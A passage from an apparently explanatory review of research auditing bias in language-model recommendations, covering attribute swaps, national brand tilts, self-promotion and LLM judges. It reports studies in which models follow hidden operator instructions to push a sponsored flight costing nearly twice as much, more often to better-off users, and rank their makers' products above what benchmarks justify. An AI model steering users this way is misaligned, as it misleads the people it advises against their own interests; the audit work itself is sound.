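Their main measure is 1 minus the overlap between the list for a user with the attribute and the list for the neutral user. If the model chose its words at random, two neutral lists would also differ, so part of the measured bias may be ordinary variation. The neutral list is also skewed toward Western films. In a larger version of the model, 91.3% of the neutral user's films were Western, compared with 94.0% for an American user and 22.0% for a Japanese user. Measured against that list, the American's recommendations appear unbiased and the Japanese user's heavily biased. Comparing the two users directly avoids making one of them the standard.

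### Stereotype or wanted personalisation

Two users may want different recommendations. Andre and colleagues ask whether recommending Italian films to an Italian speaker is personalisation or bias, and they concede that a model with a perfect score on their measure might be failing to personalise. Swapping an attribute measures how much the advice depends on it, but not whether it should.

Kantharuban and colleagues describe two mistakes an assistant can make with a user's race. If it uses race without being asked, it may steer people the way American lenders and landlords once did under redlining, which denied minority residents housing and services outside certain areas. If it ignores race when the user wants it to count, it gives worse service to people who differ from its default than to people who match it. They say identity should shape advice only when the user wants it to, and the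 assistant should disclose when it has.

The rule is hard to apply from a transcript. "Keep in mind that I am Black" is a clear request to take race into account, but a student who writes it might want historically Black universities or want to avoid campuses with a record of discrimination. Models also responded differently to this kind of request. The neighbourhoods Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users were home to only 7.8% of the Black population of the three cities, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's were home to more than half.

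An auditor can test whether an attribute is standing in for missing information by supplying that information. When Andre and colleagues added that the user was a fan of action films, the differences between many groups shrank, most visibly for "a girl". Gender adds little to a prediction once the user has stated a taste. For drills, the auditor could specify concrete walls, a budget of €100 and two batteries, then swap a man's name for a woman's. If the woman still gets a lighter drill, missing information can hardly explain the difference.

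Another test compares the assistant's advice with what members of the group choose themselves. If action films made up 30% of girls' own choices, a list with 15% would exaggerate the difference between girls and boys. If they made up 15%, the list would match the average but still be a poor fit for the many girls who love action films. Matching the group's average is therefore a weak defence when the assistant could have asked the user what they like.

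### Where a brand comes from, and who made the assistant

Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, looked for a national tilt among the recommended brands. Their framework, ChoiceEval, does not swap names. It counts where the recommended brands come from in answers to open questions, 2,070 of them on ten topics, written to suit nine types of consumer such as the budget-conscious or the health-minded. In March 2025 they put the questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 from Sweden, in English and in fresh chats, and extracted the top five recommendations from each answer. To compare American and European entities, they used

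ln[(*n*(US) + 0.5)/(*n*(Europe) + 0.5)],

where *n* counts the recommendations from each region. Zero means equal numbers. For running shoes, GPT-4o scored 1.48, which means that it named American brands about 4.4 times as often as European ones. For universities it scored 2.15, or about 8.6 times. DeepSeek's tilt was generally smaller, and for weekend trips it named European cities about 2.7 times as often as American ones.

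Equal numbers are a poor baseline. GPT-4o's score for laptops was 4.96, which corresponds to a ratio of more than 140, but Europe has few laptop makers to recommend. Rienecker and colleagues also checked some topics against outside rankings. The ten largest running-shoe companies on their list include four American and three European ones, a ratio of 1.3, so a ratio of 4.4 still looks like a tilt toward American companies.

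The tilt may have more to do with where the user is likely to live than with the brands. The models recommended Verizon and T-Mobile most often among telephone companies, and GPT-4o recommended Portland most often for a weekend trip. These would be sensible recommendations for an American, and a question in English gives a model some reason to treat the user as one. Adding "I live in Stockholm" to the prompt and changing nothing else would test this. *Your LLM Has a Passport* (Betello, Missault and colleagues, 2026) found that open models from the United States, Europe and China favoured domestic brands when ranking shopping items, and that stating the user's location could correct the rankings.

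Assistants also recommend products that compete with their makers' own. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google which AI models to use for coding, mathematics and other tasks, and compared the rankings with the models' results on performance benchmarks. The assistants placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than the benchmarks justified, and OpenAI's did this most strongly. The result depends on benchmarks being a fair measure of merit. A company's models may also have learned more about its own products, which would produce the same pattern without intent to promote them. An auditor could check whether this explains the result by giving assistants the same description of an unreleased model under different makers' names.

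### Instructions to favour a sponsor

An assistant may also favour a brand because its operator has asked it to. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. Hidden instructions encouraged the model to favour certain sponsoring airlines but did not require it. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model could offer a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers drew the sponsors at random for each trial, so that a general bias towards one airline could not explain why a model favoured sponsors.

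Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Even 28% is a substantial effect, because an adviser with no sponsor, choosing between two flights that differ mainly in price, should almost always pick the cheaper one. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference.

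The researchers also varied how well-off the user seemed. The models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users whose messages suggested a privileged occupation and 48.6% of those who seemed disadvantaged. The sponsored flight cost more than an equivalent one, so personalisation worked against the better-off users here.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open models and on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and the main result held. The open models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, and the two OpenAI models in 53.0%. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the airline's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by 78 to 80 points.

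Swapping one attribute controls what goes into the model, but the answers still have to be classified, and these studies used another language model as the judge. In one early version, the judge used up its output limit on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7%. In another, the judge's input included the tested model's private reasoning, which contained the word "sponsoring", and the judge wrongly classified the user as informed. Even with such errors fixed, three different judges gave sponsored rates of 47%, 65% and 71% on the same replies. Differences between two conditions scored by the same judge are safer to report than the rates themselves.

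Maier and colleagues also tested what users can do about it. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rate fell to 1.0% for the open models and to zero for the other two. Maier and colleagues credit the table in their title, but the request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. Stating only that price rule, without asking for a table, cut the rate to 2.4% on the open models, so the rule may explain most of the drop.

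These experiments show how easily an operator could tilt the advice through hidden instructions, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT has such instructions. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on the consumer product because only the company can change its instructions.

### From a fixed set back to an ordinary chat

In the experiments with product pages and flights, the researchers chose the options, whereas a shopper who asks an assistant which drill to buy supplies none. A fair objection is that this design turns an open question into a recommender system's task of ranking a known list, and that the effects may not carry over to ordinary chats.

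The two studies by Monaco and colleagues partly support the objection. In open answers, brands with more searches got more mentions. With five pages fixed in advance, the better-known brand had no significant advantage. Fame may help a brand get into an answer but do little for it afterwards, which would fit Jack and colleagues' finding that prominent brands surface far more often but are no more likely to be recommended once they do. The two studies also measured different outcomes, so this explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, a small drill maker could pass a swap test and still never appear in a real answer.

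These experiments can also overstate the effect of a name, because identical pages leave a model nothing else to choose by. In *Incumbent Advantage*, brand mattered far less once the products differed in quality, as real drills do.

Giving an assistant a fixed set of candidates leaves out the search, but it is a fair model of the next step when the assistant chooses from a short list. An assistant that searches the web chooses among the pages it has just read, and a booking assistant chooses from a list of flights. Monaco and colleagues used five pages because GPT-5.5 and Gemini had cited an average of 4.6 and 5.3 sources per answer in the open audit.

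Kantharuban and colleagues tested a narrower version of the objection. Their models could name any neighbourhood but had to reply in a rigid data format, and earlier research had found that constraining a model's replies can change their content. They repeated the neighbourhood test with replies in ordinary sentences, from which a second model extracted the names. The pattern held, although the effects changed more in size than in direction. For Black users of GPT-4o, an explicit statement gave a share of 34.6%, almost the same as before, while a club, job or hobby gave 26.4% instead of 19.7%.

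Wu and colleagues also tested free replies instead of a forced choice. The user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and the researchers recorded whether the assistant mentioned the sponsored flight anyway. GPT-5.1 did so in more than 80% of replies under every condition, and all the models did so at least some of the time. The sponsor thus still influenced free-text replies, though the flights came from the researchers' list.

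Testing a provider's name in a fully open chat is harder, because an auditor can change what a user writes but not what a model has learned about DeWalt. An auditor could run a partial test through the API by connecting the model to a search tool that returns real pages, with the brand changed on one of them, then asking an ordinary question and counting how often the answer recommends that brand. The experiment by Monaco and colleagues allows a first check, since each model wrote an answer in prose before it gave its ranking. Coding those answers would show whether a page that dropped from third to fourth in the ranking also lost its recommendation in the text.
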